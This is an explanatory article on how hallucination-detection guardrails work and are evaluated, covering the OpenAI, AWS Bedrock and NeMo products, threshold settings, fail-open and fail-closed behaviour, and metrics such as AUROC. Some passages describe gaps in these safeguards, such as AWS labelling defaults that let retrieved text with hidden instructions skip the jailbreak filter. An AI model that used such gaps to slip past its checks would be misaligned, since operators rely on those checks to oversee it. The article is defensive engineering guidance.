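# Hallucination detection as a guardrail: how it works and how it is measured alongside jailbreak and PII filters

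## What guardrails check and what counts as a hallucination

A guardrail is a separate check on the text that goes into or comes out of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. It can block, edit or flag that text. Companies add guardrails, often several at a time, to customer-service assistants, document search tools and similar applications. A hallucination check is a guardrail that looks for unsupported or false claims in a model's answer. It commonly runs beside a jailbreak filter, which looks for attempts to make the model break its rules, and a PII filter, which finds personally identifiable information, such as names or card numbers, and masks or blocks it. Each guardrail contains a detector, the model or rule that produces the score or verdict the guardrail acts on.

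### A check outside the model

*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) distinguishes internal safeguards from external ones. Developers build internal safeguards into the model by fine-tuning it on good answers or using people's ratings of its answers to guide further training. External safeguards, which include guardrails, leave the model unchanged and use a second model or a classifier to filter the text going into and out of it.

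Training adds no extra work when the model answers, whereas external guardrails can require extra model calls, which add delay and engineering work, according to *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026). But a developer can attach an external guardrail to a model that someone else trained. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a guardrail service that adds a layer on top of a model's own safeguards and can also be applied to models from OpenAI and Google, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. Such a guardrail only affects which answers reach the user and in what form; it does not make the model hallucinate less.

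To block a bad answer, a guardrail has to act before the answer reaches the user. Langfuse, a company that sells monitoring tools for LLM applications, offers a hallucination score that arrives after the answer has been sent. Langfuse's *Hallucination detection for LLM apps* states that this score cannot block a bad answer, and reserves the word "guardrail" for a check that stops an answer before it is delivered. The same detector could be used for either the score or the guardrail.

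OpenAI publishes an open-source guardrails library with three stages at which a check can run. OpenAI's *Quickstart* describes them as follows:

- **Preflight** checks run before the application calls the model. Masking personal data fits here, because the model then never receives it.
- **Input** checks run on the user's message while the model is already working on its reply, so the user does not wait for one and then the other. OpenAI's example is jailbreak detection.
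- **Output** checks run on the finished answer. OpenAI's example is fact checking.

AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes a similar order. The service first tests the user's input against all the filters the customer has switched on, in parallel. If any filter blocks the input, the user gets a preset message and the service discards the model's output. Otherwise the service also tests the answer, then blocks it, masks the sensitive parts or passes it on unchanged. For agents, meaning models that operate other software, Microsoft also checks the request an agent is about to send to a tool and the content that comes back.

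The UK government's chatbot has a simpler arrangement. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a technical page last updated in April 2026, describes one check of the user's question for jailbreak attempts and another of the model's answer for content such as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. Each check is an additional call to a language model, which is given rules to apply.

Some risks occur only in the prompt or only in the response. *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of IBM models that each detect many risks, and lists where each risk can occur. Violence and profanity can occur in either place. It lists jailbreaking only under prompts, and groundedness, which is whether the reference text supports every claim in an answer, only under responses.

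### Where hallucination sits among the categories

Vendors categorize guardrails differently, but all three lists below cover hallucination. Guardrails AI, which sells and ranks guardrails, named six categories in *Introducing the AI Guardrails Index* (2025). OpenAI lists eight built-in checks for its library. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six safeguards.

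| What the check looks for | Guardrails AI | OpenAI Guardrails | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsupported or false claims | Hallucination Detection | Hallucination Detection | Contextual grounding checks; Automated Reasoning checks |
| Attempts to break the model's rules | Jailbreak Prevention | Jailbreak | "Prompt Attack", a category within content filters |
| Personal data | PII Detection | Contains PII | Sensitive information filters |
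| Harmful or offensive content | Content Moderation | Moderation; NSFW Text | Content filters |
| Unwanted subjects | Restricted Topics | Off Topic Prompts | Denied topics |
| Competitors or listed words | Competitor Presence | none | Word filters |
| Other | none | URL Filter; Custom Prompt Check | none |

The rows correspond only roughly. Amazon classifies jailbreaks as harmful content, along with hate speech and violence, and has two separate safeguards for hallucination. The contextual grounding check compares an answer with source documents. The Automated Reasoning check tests the answer against logical rules that the customer defines; AWS's *Create your guardrail* gives the example of a shop's chatbot that may recommend only products in the inventory.

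OpenAI's *Guardrails* page lists the library's jailbreak check under content safety, its PII check under data protection, and its hallucination check under content quality, next to the check for off-topic prompts. Putting the hallucination check under content quality is sensible because it mostly deals with model mistakes, whereas a jailbreak filter usually deals with people trying to get past it.

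### Three failures that share a name

It is less clear which mistakes count as hallucinations. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) traces the word to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to its source. Summarisation researchers then used it for anything in a summary that the source document did not support, even if it was true. Once models could answer general questions from memory, many writers extended the term to any fluent statement that is factually wrong. Guardrail products have since also applied it to answers that don't address the question.

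*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of an answer that is true but counts as a hallucination because it contradicts the source document. A user gives the model a document which says that the most recent Summer Olympics took place on Mars in 2024, and asks where, according to the document, the 2024 games took place. The model answers "Paris".

| Answer | Supported by the document? | True in the world? | Answers the question? |
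| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Paris." | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Mars." | Yes | No | Yes |
| "The most recent Summer Olympics was in 2024." | Yes | Yes | No |

A groundedness check should flag the first answer and pass the other two. A fact-checker with an encyclopedia would flag only the second, and a relevance check only the third.

In practice, the document often comes from retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the application searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's prompt. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to an open-book exam. Asked for the year of a court decision, a model without retrieval relies on its training, and for an obscure case it may produce a plausible but wrong year. With RAG, the application first looks up the case and adds the record to the prompt.

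RAG reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. Magesh and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and found that each tool hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of them. They tested early 2024 products, so the figures are out of date. Their account of how loosely the sellers used the word "hallucination" has held up better. LexisNexis promised "hallucination-free" linked citations, which was true in the narrow sense that its tool linked to real documents. But when asked about notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, the tool offered a real case that another judge had decided.

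Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was factually wrong or cited a source that did not support it. Under this definition, a correct statement about the constitutional right to same-sex marriage is a hallucination if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case on a different subject. If the statement had no citation, it would count as incomplete instead.

Amazon's grounding check also counts irrelevant answers as hallucinations. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* describes separate scores for grounding and relevance, and the service treats an answer as a hallucination if either score falls below the threshold at which the guardrail acts. The third Olympics answer, which is supported and true, would therefore count as a hallucination. Langfuse advises using separate evaluators for grounding and relevance because an answer can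 fail either one independently. That seems the better practice for anyone trying to repair an application, since an off-topic answer and an invented one need different fixes.

A harder disagreement is over claims that the reference text neither supports nor contradicts. Liu and colleagues propose that anyone using the term "hallucination" should first specify what counts as the truth for the task, what part of it the model could see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. Each claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination only if at least one claim is false. In one of their examples, a model describes Freedonia, the fictional country in a Marx Brothers film, and says it has two million inhabitants. The retrieved document doesn't give the population, so that claim is unknown and would not by itself make the answer a hallucination.

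A groundedness check is stricter. AWS counts any new information in an answer as ungrounded, and the stricter of the service's two versions lowers the score even for reasonable inferences. Langfuse's argument for strictness is that an application that promises answers based on its documents cannot verify an extra claim, even though the claim may well be true. That argument is convincing for a bank's chatbot quoting fees, but weaker for a general assistant, whose users may want it to add information from outside the documents.

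The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination are also defined in two ways. Older work calls a contradiction of the source intrinsic and an unverifiable addition extrinsic. Bang and colleagues use intrinsic for anything inconsistent with the input, including additions, and extrinsic for anything inconsistent with the model's training data. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) follows the newer usage, while Langfuse follows the older. Readers therefore need to know which definition the testers used to interpret a score for detecting "extrinsic hallucinations".

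### What each filter needs to see

A PII filter can often detect personal data from the text alone. A card number has a recognisable format, so a fixed pattern will find it. Names are harder, since "Jordan" may be a customer or a country, but the rest of the sentence usually shows which is meant. AWS's filter combines fixed patterns with a machine-learning model that uses the surrounding words.

Jailbreak filters have to judge what a person is trying to do, using only the conversation as evidence. OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* page defines the target as adversarial intent to obtain restricted output, and excludes content that is merely harmful. A blunt request for something dangerous is therefore a matter for the moderation filter. Intent may emerge only over several messages that are each harmless alone, so OpenAI's filter reads up to ten turns of the conversation by default.

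A groundedness check needs more than the text it is checking. Nothing in the sentence "The monthly fee is $10" shows whether it is a hallucination, so the detector needs a reference text to compare it with. AWS requires the user's question as well as the reference text and the model's answer, and runs the check only on output because there is no answer to compare until the model has replied. According to OpenAI's *Hallucination Detection* page, developers must likewise supply a store of reference documents.

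An answer can be ungrounded even when every detail in it appears in the source passage. Padhi and colleagues give the example of a passage saying that Jonas Mekas first showed Andy Warhol's film *Eat* on July 16, 1964, and that Mekas was born on December 24, 1922. An answer stating that he first showed the film on December 24, 1922 is ungrounded because it gives his birth date as the date of the screening. A search for matching words would miss this error.

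Because the check depends on a second text, it can also fail when that text is wrong or irrelevant. If the document says the Olympics are on Mars, a perfect groundedness check approves the answer "Mars". If the search fetched the wrong passages, the check may flag a true answer as unsupported. Padhi and colleagues treat this retrieval failure as a separate risk, which they call context relevance. One of the legal tools that Magesh and colleagues examined stated an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had overruled, drawing it from a real court opinion that described the old rule. A detector comparing the answer with that opinion could well have found nothing wrong.

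### Counting right and wrong verdicts

Suppose we run a hallucination check on 100 answers. People have already compared each answer with the reference text and labelled 20 as containing an unsupported claim. A "positive" is an answer that the check flags, so a true positive is a flagged answer that does contain an unsupported claim.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
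| Answer has an unsupported claim | 16 true positives | 4 false negatives | 20 |
| Answer is fully supported | 8 false positives | 72 true negatives | 80 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

The usual measures all come from these four counts:

- Precision is the share of flagged answers that deserved the flag: 16/24, or 67%.
- Recall is the share of bad answers that the detector caught: 16/20, or 80%.
- The false positive rate is the share of good answers that it flagged: 8/80, or 10%.
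- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.73. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers, so a detector cannot earn a high F1 by flagging everything.
- Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracy on bad answers (80%) and on good ones (72/80, or 90%), which gives 85%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that were right, is 88% here. It can make a useless detector look good, because one that never flags anything would still score 80% on these answers. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing. F1 also gives an incomplete picture, because its formula leaves out the 72 true negatives.

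All of these numbers also depend on how the labellers defined a hallucination. Suppose that 3 of the 16 caught answers were like "Paris", true but unsupported by the document, and that the other 13 and the 4 missed ones were false. If the labels had recorded factual truth instead of support by the document, those 3 would have been false positives. Precision would drop from 67% to 54% and F1 from 0.73 to 0.63, even though the detector's verdicts on the 100 answers would be unchanged.

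## How a hallucination check is built into an application

Consider an online shop whose chatbot answers questions about returns. The shop's policy has three rules:

- Customers can return unused items for a refund within 14 days of delivery.
- Customers can exchange sale items but cannot get a refund for them.
- Return postage costs $5.

A customer asks how long they have to return a jacket. The model drafts this reply: "You have 30 days from delivery, and return postage costs $5." The postage is right but the deadline is wrong, so a customer who trusted the reply could send the jacket back on day 20 and get no refund.

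### From draft answer to verdict

In an application that uses RAG, the draft goes through several steps before the customer sees anything:

1. The application searches the shop's documents and finds the return policy.
2. The model drafts an answer from the policy and the question.
3. The application passes the draft to the hallucination check, which either gets the reference text from the application or searches for it.
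4. The detector compares the draft with the reference text. Here "$5" agrees with the policy and "30 days" does not.
5. The detector produces a score, and the guardrail compares the score with its threshold.
6. The application sends the draft, blocks it, adds a warning or tries to correct it.

The fifth step is easy to misconfigure because a high score has opposite meanings in different products. OpenAI's score is the detector's confidence that the text is wrong, so its check flags answers that score at or above the threshold. AWS's grounding score is higher for better-supported answers, so its check acts on those that score below the threshold. To flag fewer good answers, a developer would raise the threshold in OpenAI's check but lower it in AWS's. Both companies suggest 0.7 as a starting point (AWS only for some uses), but the two values aren't comparable.

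Each of these scores covers the whole answer. The shop's draft contains one correct claim and one false one, so if the check blocks the draft, the customer doesn't get the correct postage price.

Blocking is the simplest response to a bad score. AWS's reference page *GuardrailContextualGroundingFilterConfig* lists two actions for the grounding check. "BLOCK" replaces the answer with a preset message. "NONE" lets the answer through and records the detection in a trace, a log that the developer can inspect. The shop can start with "NONE", run the check on real conversations for a few weeks, read the answers it would have blocked, and adjust the threshold before any customer is affected.

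Neither setting corrects the answer. To correct it, the shop's developers would have to write code that sends the draft back to the model, points out the unsupported claim, requests a new version and checks that version too.

Without such a step, a customer can be left with no answer even though the documents contain one. AWS's *Guardrails for Amazon Bedrock can now detect hallucinations and safeguard apps* (2024), which announced the grounding check, shows this in a demonstration with a list of bank fees. Asked about transaction charges on a checking account, the model replied with the monthly fee. The check correctly blocked the reply as irrelevant, but the user never learned the transaction charges, which the list gave as 1% for international transfers and nothing for domestic ones.

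### OpenAI's check runs its own search

The check in OpenAI's guardrails library has four settings: the model that judges the text, the threshold, the collection of reference documents, and whether to return an explanation. The detector is an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to grade text. The default judge is gpt-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025.

The reference documents sit in a vector store, a database that represents passages as lists of numbers so that a search can match them by meaning even when the wording differs. The shop would upload documents such as its return policy and delivery terms, then configure the check with the vector store's identifier.

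The check takes the model's answer and searches the store for passages relevant to its claims. A developer can add the check to a chatbot that answers without retrieving any documents. In OpenAI's sample code, for example, the request to the chatbot contains only a false statement about Microsoft's revenue, and the check still compares the reply with the store.

If the check runs its own search, a RAG application searches twice, once to write the answer and once to check it, and the two searches may find different passages. Suppose the chatbot finds the return policy and correctly answers "14 days", but the check's search finds only a page about the shop's Christmas returns. The check could then flag the correct answer as a hallucination.

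OpenAI advises starting with a threshold of 0.7. Developers who get too many borderline flags can raise it to 0.8 or 0.9, and those who want to catch subtler errors can lower it to 0.6. The check is meant to flag claims that the documents clearly contradict or do not support, and to ignore opinions and questions.

By default, the developer gets back only a verdict and a confidence score, along with technical details such as the threshold. Switching on the optional reasoning adds four fields. For the shop's draft, they might look like this:

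| Field | What it might contain |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning | The claim about the deadline contradicts the return policy |
| Type of hallucination | Factual error |
| Hallucinated statements | "You have 30 days from delivery" |
| Verified statements | "Return postage costs $5" |

If the draft had instead included a promise of free gift wrapping, which the policy doesn't mention, the type would be "unsupported claim". OpenAI recommends using these fields during development and turning them off in live use to save money and time. With the fields off, the application can flag an answer but can't identify which statement is wrong, so it can't remove that statement or ask the model to fix it. A shop that wants to correct answers, not just block them, probably needs to leave the fields on.

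### When the judge's output is unusable

The judge is a language model, and it sometimes fails to return its verdict in the format the library expects. The library then reports the answer as not flagged, sets the confidence to 0.0 and adds an error message. Engineers call this failing open, because the safeguard lets everything through when it breaks.

This result, which OpenAI calls a "safe default", keeps the chatbot working but does not protect the customer. An unchecked reply looks the same as one that passed, so the 30-day deadline reaches the customer with no warning. The shop may not notice either. If its software reads only the verdict and the score, a failed check looks like an answer that comfortably passed.

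Suppose the chatbot sends 10,000 answers a month, 5% of them contain an unsupported claim, and the judge's output is malformed 1% of the time. Then 100 answers go out unchecked each month, and about 5 of those contain an unsupported claim if the judge fails equally often on good and bad answers. The number would be higher if long or complicated answers are more likely to contain errors and also more likely to cause malformed output.

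Developers can avoid most of this by looking for the error message and treating any answer that has one as unchecked. The application could then run the check again or pass the question to staff. A missing or invalid vector store is less dangerous because the library throws an error, which developers are likely to see when they first test the application.

### Amazon Bedrock gives two scores

An application that uses AWS's contextual grounding check must supply the reference text, question and answer, and label each one. The check does not search for anything itself. The reference text can be up to 100,000 characters long, the question up to 1,000 and the answer up to 5,000. The service combines multiple reference passages and evaluates them together.

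In the RAG applications AWS had in mind at launch, the reference text is the set of passages retrieved when the model was writing its answer. The model and the detector therefore use the same passages, which avoids the mismatch that two separate searches can cause.

The grounding and relevance scores each have a separate threshold, between 0 and 0.99. The service rejects a threshold of 1 because it would block everything. "You have 30 days" should get a low grounding score and a high relevance score. If the whole reply to a question about deadlines is "Return postage costs $5", it should get a high grounding score and a low relevance score.

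Separate thresholds let a developer be strict about one kind of failure and lenient about the other. AWS's launch demonstration used 0.85 for grounding and 0.5 for relevance. In one example, the question was about a credit card's transaction charge. The list of fees didn't include one, but it gave 23.99% as the late payment charge, so a reply that gives 23.99% as the transaction charge uses a number from the source for the wrong fee. The answer scored below 0.85 for grounding, and the service blocked it.

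To calculate the relevance score, the service divides an answer into chunks and treats the whole answer as relevant if any one chunk is relevant to the question. A reply that gives the return deadline and then three paragraphs about the shop's loyalty scheme would still pass.

The relevance check is harder to use with chatbots that stream their answers, displaying the words as the model produces them. The service can't mark an answer as irrelevant until it has processed the last chunk, and AWS warns that the full answer can reach the user before then. A shop that wants the check to block irrelevant answers would have to hold each answer back until it is complete.

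Text labelled only as "query" or "grounding source" goes to the grounding check and to no other filter. If the shop labels the customer's message only as the query, the jailbreak and PII filters skip it. They also skip retrieved documents labelled only as grounding sources, which could contain personal data or hidden instructions to the model. This is an odd default, because a developer who adds a hallucination check could switch off part of the jailbreak filter without realising it. AWS's remedy is to give the text a second label so that the other filters check it too.

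### Classic and Standard tiers

AWS offers the grounding check in two versions, Classic and Standard. Classic is the default and the stricter of the two.

Suppose the customer mentions that the jacket arrived on 1 March, and the chatbot replies, "Good choice! You can return it until 15 March." The date is correct, but the policy gives the limit only as "14 days". Classic would lower the score for both the date and the friendly opening. The Standard tier supports answers that include reasoning or conversation. It also scores differently worded answers with the same meaning more consistently, so "two weeks" and "14 days" should get more similar scores.

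AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* recommends the Standard tier for applications where strict grounding blocks too many valid answers, and most customer-service chatbots probably fit that description. Standard also works in many languages, whereas the Classic tier supports only English, French and Spanish. AWS calls Standard "more robust" but gives no measurements, so a shop would need to test it on its own conversations.

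Standard is available for grounding checks in only 11 of AWS's data-centre regions, in the United States, the European Union and Japan, and a request from any other region fails. It also requires customers to let AWS route the checking to other regions, which may be a problem for a company whose rules limit where its data can go.

A threshold set for one tier does not carry over to the other, because the same answer can get different scores. AWS suggests 0.7 for both scores as a starting point for conversational uses of Standard, and tells customers to retest before they switch. Customers can also switch by accident, because an update replaces a guardrail's entire configuration and returns it to Classic if the update leaves out the tier. The shop's thresholds would then stay the same while the scores changed, and its chatbot would probably start refusing to answer ordinary questions.

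In its 2024 launch post, AWS reported that its guardrails filter "over 75%" of hallucinated answers in RAG and summarisation. This is AWS's own figure for a product it sells, and it measures only recall. A check that blocked every answer would have 100% recall, so the figure needs a false positive rate alongside it, which AWS did not give.

### NeMo Guardrails has one check for each situation

NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking* documents two guardrails, which the company calls "rails", in its open-source toolkit NeMo Guardrails. The fact-checking rail needs reference text, but the hallucination rail does not.

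The fact-checking rail gives an LLM judge the retrieved passages and the draft answer, with a prompt to output yes or no on whether the passages support the answer. The toolkit turns the output into a number between 0 and 1, and the chatbot refuses to respond if the number is below 0.5. NVIDIA uses a number only so that the rail works with the same code as detectors that produce real scores. Because the judge outputs yes or no, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 should make no difference. A developer who wants a stricter check has to rewrite the judge's prompt or use a different detector. NVIDIA supports two models built for this work, AlignScore and Lynx, and recommends them where the judge does not follow its prompt reliably.

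The developer chooses which replies the rail checks. The shop could switch it on for questions about returns and leave it off for small talk, which saves a model call on every small-talk reply. But the application first has to recognise that a question is about returns. A customer who writes "the jacket's too small, what now?" might not trigger the check, although the reply could easily contain a deadline.

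The fact-checking rail also handles one kind of judge failure in the opposite way from OpenAI's library. A judge that reasons at length can reach its output limit before it gives a verdict. NeMo then returns a score of 0.0, which on its scale means the answer is inaccurate, so the rail fails closed and blocks the answer. OpenAI's library also returns 0.0 when its judge fails, but there the score means no confidence that anything is wrong, so the answer goes through.

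Failing closed means the customer gets a refusal even when the draft may have been fine. If the judge's output limit is too low, the chatbot could refuse nearly everything. Failing closed still seems the better choice for a shop's return policy, because customers complain about refusals and the shop will find out quickly, whereas unchecked answers can go unnoticed for months.

NVIDIA's hallucination rail is for answers generated without source documents. It sends the model the same question again, twice by default, and then prompts a language model to check whether the original answer agrees with the new ones. If they disagree, the rail can send the answer with a warning that it "is prone to hallucination and may not be accurate", or block it and reply "I don't know the answer to that."

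This tests consistency, not groundedness. It may work well when a model makes up someone's date of birth, because made-up dates tend to vary. It would work poorly for questions about the shop's return policy, because many shops allow 30 days. A model with no information about this shop's policy might well answer "30 days" all three times, and the rail would let the answer through. The fact-checking rail is a better choice for NeMo users who have the relevant document.

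### Checks between an agent's steps

All of these checks examine an answer the model has already written, but an agent may do something irreversible before it writes one. The shop's agent might look up an order, read the return policy, issue a refund and then write to the customer. If it misreads the policy, a check on its final message comes too late to stop the refund.

In June 2026, AWS released an interface for running individual checks at any step of an agent's work. It offers content filters, detection of prompt attacks (including jailbreaks) and detection of personal data, but no grounding check, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026). The user guide, *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application*, and the technical reference, *InvokeGuardrailChecks*, cover only the same kinds of check. The interface returns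 scores between 0 and 1, and the application decides whether to block, retry or ask a person to review the step.

AWS has not explained why it left out the grounding check. One plausible reason is that the check needs reference text, and the request format described in AWS's *Concepts* has labels for text from the system's instructions, the user and the model, but none for a source document. The format cannot be the whole explanation, because AWS could have added the label that its older interface already has.

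AWS has since added two checks to the new interface, neither of which detects hallucinations. AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds session-aware guardrails in gated preview* (2026), a summary of an AWS announcement from November 29, describes both checks, which are available only to selected customers. One detects prompt attacks that develop over several turns, and the other detects security threats such as commands that expose passwords.

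A developer can still check grounding partway through an agent's work with the older interface, ApplyGuardrail, which evaluates any text the application sends it. The shop's agent could write down its reading of the policy ("this jacket qualifies for a refund because it arrived 9 days ago"), and the application could check that sentence against the policy and the order record before issuing the refund.

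### What no setting will catch

Suppose the shop used to allow 30 days, cut this to 14, and left the old page in its document collection. With Bedrock, if the search finds only the old page, the model writes "30 days", and the detector checks the answer against that same page and passes it. If the search finds both pages, the service combines them into a reference text that supports either deadline. OpenAI's check searches separately, so it might find the new page and catch the error, but it might equally find the old page and flag a correct answer of "14 days". Changing the detection threshold doesn't fix this, so the shop has to delete the old page.

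Adding more documents can make the check worse. OpenAI recommends short, authoritative sources over large collections. When it tested its check with document stores of different sizes, three of the four judge models were worse at separating good statements from bad ones with the largest store than with the smallest. OpenAI attributes this to searching by meaning, which finds passages that resemble the claim but don't confirm or refute it. In the shop's case, a search for the return deadline could bring up the shop's terms for returning goods to its suppliers.

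A missing document causes the opposite error. If the shop has never written down its rules on gift cards, a groundedness check should flag any claim about them, including a true one. Repeated flags on one subject show the shop which page it needs to write.

Other claims depend on facts stored elsewhere. "Your jacket arrived on 1 March" may be true, but the return policy cannot confirm it, so the application would have to add the customer's order record to the reference text. The detector also needs the order record to establish that this jacket was in the sale and that the customer can therefore only exchange it.

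The checks are also poor at catching omissions. If a customer asks whether the shop gives refunds, "Yes, within 14 days of delivery" is relevant, and the first rule of the policy supports it. But the answer omits the exception for sale items, so the customer could buy a discounted coat thinking it can be refunded. A groundedness check examines only the claims in the answer, so it would not flag the omission.

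Some misleading sentences make no factual claim. OpenAI's check ignores questions, so "Would you like me to extend your return period to 60 days?" could pass even if the shop never grants extensions. A rule forbidding the chatbot to offer extensions would be more reliable. AWS's Automated Reasoning checks are one way to enforce such a rule, but the quality of their results depends on how well the customer, here the shop, has defined the rules, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026).

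## How a guardrail's verdicts are scored

Most detectors give each answer a score and compare it with a threshold to reach a verdict. Precision, recall and the false positive rate therefore depend on where the threshold is set.

The rows below list ten hypothetical answers, four of which contain an unsupported claim, from highest score to lowest. A higher score means the detector is more confident that something is wrong. Each row shows the results when the threshold is set at that answer's score, so the guardrail flags that answer and every answer above it.

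| Answer | Score | Label | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.95 | Unsupported | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| B | 0.90 | Unsupported | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| C | 0.80 | Supported | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| D | 0.75 | Unsupported | 75% | 17% | 75% |
| E | 0.60 | Supported | 75% | 33% | 60% |
| F | 0.45 | Supported | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| G | 0.40 | Unsupported | 100% | 50% | 57% |
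| H | 0.30 | Supported | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| I | 0.20 | Supported | 100% | 83% | 44% |
| J | 0.10 | Supported | 100% | 100% | 40% |

With a threshold of 0.90, the guardrail catches two of the four bad answers and raises no false alarms. Catching D as well means accepting a false alarm on C, which scores higher than D. Catching G means flagging half of the good answers. As the threshold falls, recall and the false positive rate can only rise or stay the same. Precision can rise or fall, and here it rises from 50% to 57% when the threshold drops from 0.45 to 0.40.

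### The curve and its area

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots each row as a point, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and recall on the vertical axis. It starts at the bottom left, where the guardrail flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A perfect detector's curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top. Random scores give a diagonal line on average.

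AUROC is the area under this curve. It also equals the chance that a random bad answer scores above a random good one, which makes it easy to work out by counting pairs:

AUROC = (pairs where the bad answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Four bad answers and six good ones make 24 pairs of one bad and one good answer. A and B each outscore all six good answers, D outscores five and G outscores three. The bad answer scores higher in 20 of the 24 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. A perfect detector would get 1, and random scores would average 0.5.

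AUROC is calculated without a threshold and therefore without verdicts, so an AUROC of 0.83 doesn't mean that 83% of the verdicts are right. If we halved all ten scores, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but a guardrail with a threshold of 0.7 would flag nothing.

A guardrail's false positive rate can also rise when a developer updates the underlying language model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) studied detectors that use a language model's internal activity to find harmful prompts. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then replaced the language model with a newer version without changing the detector or threshold. In the worst of 18 comparisons, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058, so a team monitoring only AUROC would have missed the increase.

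AUROC is useful for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it is a poor guide to how a detector will perform in an application. *HalluGuard* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUROC of up to 84.59% on RAGTruth, a public collection of model answers in which people marked the hallucinations. Its other detection measure is the area under the precision-recall curve. A developer can't tell from either figure how many good answers the detector would block.

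### Precision at a fixed recall, and recall at a fixed false positive rate

Two other measures each describe a single point on the curve.

**Precision at a fixed recall** is the share of flags that are correct when the threshold is set to catch a chosen share of hallucinations. To catch at least 80% of the bad answers in the table, the filter needs a threshold of 0.40, where precision is 57%. This measure suits a team whose staff read every flagged answer, because they can use it to estimate how much time they will spend on false alarms.

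**Recall at a fixed false positive rate** is the share of bad answers a filter catches when it may flag only a set share of good ones. The detector in the table catches 75% of bad answers when it may flag 20% of good ones, and 50% when the limit is 10%. This metric suits a guardrail that blocks answers automatically. Most answers in live traffic are usually good, so the false positive rate is close to the share of all customers who get a needless refusal.

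The right recall target depends on what happens after a mistake. *Prior-matched evaluation of operational Earth-observation classifiers* (2026) describes a system that looks for ocean waves in satellite images and keeps recall at or above 0.80. The system reprocesses its images and can recover some of the waves it missed, whereas each false alarm takes up an expert's time. A shop's chatbot has no second chance to catch a wrong return deadline once a customer has read it, so the shop might well want recall above 0.80.

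Recall can fall sharply when the limit on false positives is strict. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested the smaller version of Lynx, a detector that NeMo Guardrails supports. On RAGTruth, at its default threshold, it classified 85.7% of answers correctly, catching 75.6% of the hallucinations and flagging 12.2% of the good answers. When the researchers tightened the threshold to allow 5% false positives, recall fell to 32.5%, and at 1% it fell to 6.9%.

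In this test, Lynx wrote out its reasoning before each verdict. Chegini and colleagues found that such reasoning pushes a detector's confidence towards the extremes, even when it is wrong. Some good answers therefore score as high as the worst hallucinations, and a threshold high enough to pass those answers also passes most of the hallucinations.

### When many answers get the same score

A language model that gives its confidence as a number tends to reuse a few values. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026) asked models how sure they were of their own answers, and the typical model said 90 or more out of 100 on 91% of the questions in one collection. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found a similar pattern when LLM judges rated other models' responses, with ratings that clustered near the top of the scale and often tied.

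Suppose a judge scores our ten answers using only 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. It gives 0.9 to A, B, C and D, 0.5 to E, F and G, and 0.1 to the rest.

| Threshold | Answers flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 0.9 | None | 0% | 0% | Undefined |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.9 | A to D | 75% | 17% | 75% |
| Above 0.1, up to 0.5 | A to G | 100% | 50% | 57% |
| 0.1 or below | All | 100% | 100% | 40% |

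Moving the threshold from 0.6 to 0.8 now doesn't change the flags. A developer who followed OpenAI's advice to raise it from 0.7 to 0.8 or 0.9 would see the same flags as before.

The coarse judge also can't flag A and B without flagging C, because all three have the same score. The original detector could flag A and B alone, catching half of the bad answers with no false alarms. If the limit on false positives is 10%, the coarse judge's only threshold that meets it flags nothing, so recall falls from 50% to 0%.

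The AUROC rises slightly, from 0.83 to 0.85. Each tied pair counts as half, and the judge gains more from pairs it used to rank wrongly than it loses from pairs it used to rank correctly. As *Refining Uniform Discrimination Metrics* explains for models that predict where species live, ties produce diagonal lines between the points on the ROC curve. The AUROC includes the area under those lines, although no threshold produces the points along them. A guardrail could reach those points only by flagging a random share of the tied answers, which would be hard to justify to a customer.

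This explains some odd figures in OpenAI's test of its jailbreak filter. The default judge has an AUROC of 0.928 and a precision of 0.968 at a recall of 0.90, but its precision drops to 0.500 at a recall of 0.95. Half of the test conversations were jailbreaks, so a filter that flagged everything would also have a precision of 0.500. OpenAI also reports a recall of 0.000 at a 1% false positive rate, which looks as if the filter catches nothing.

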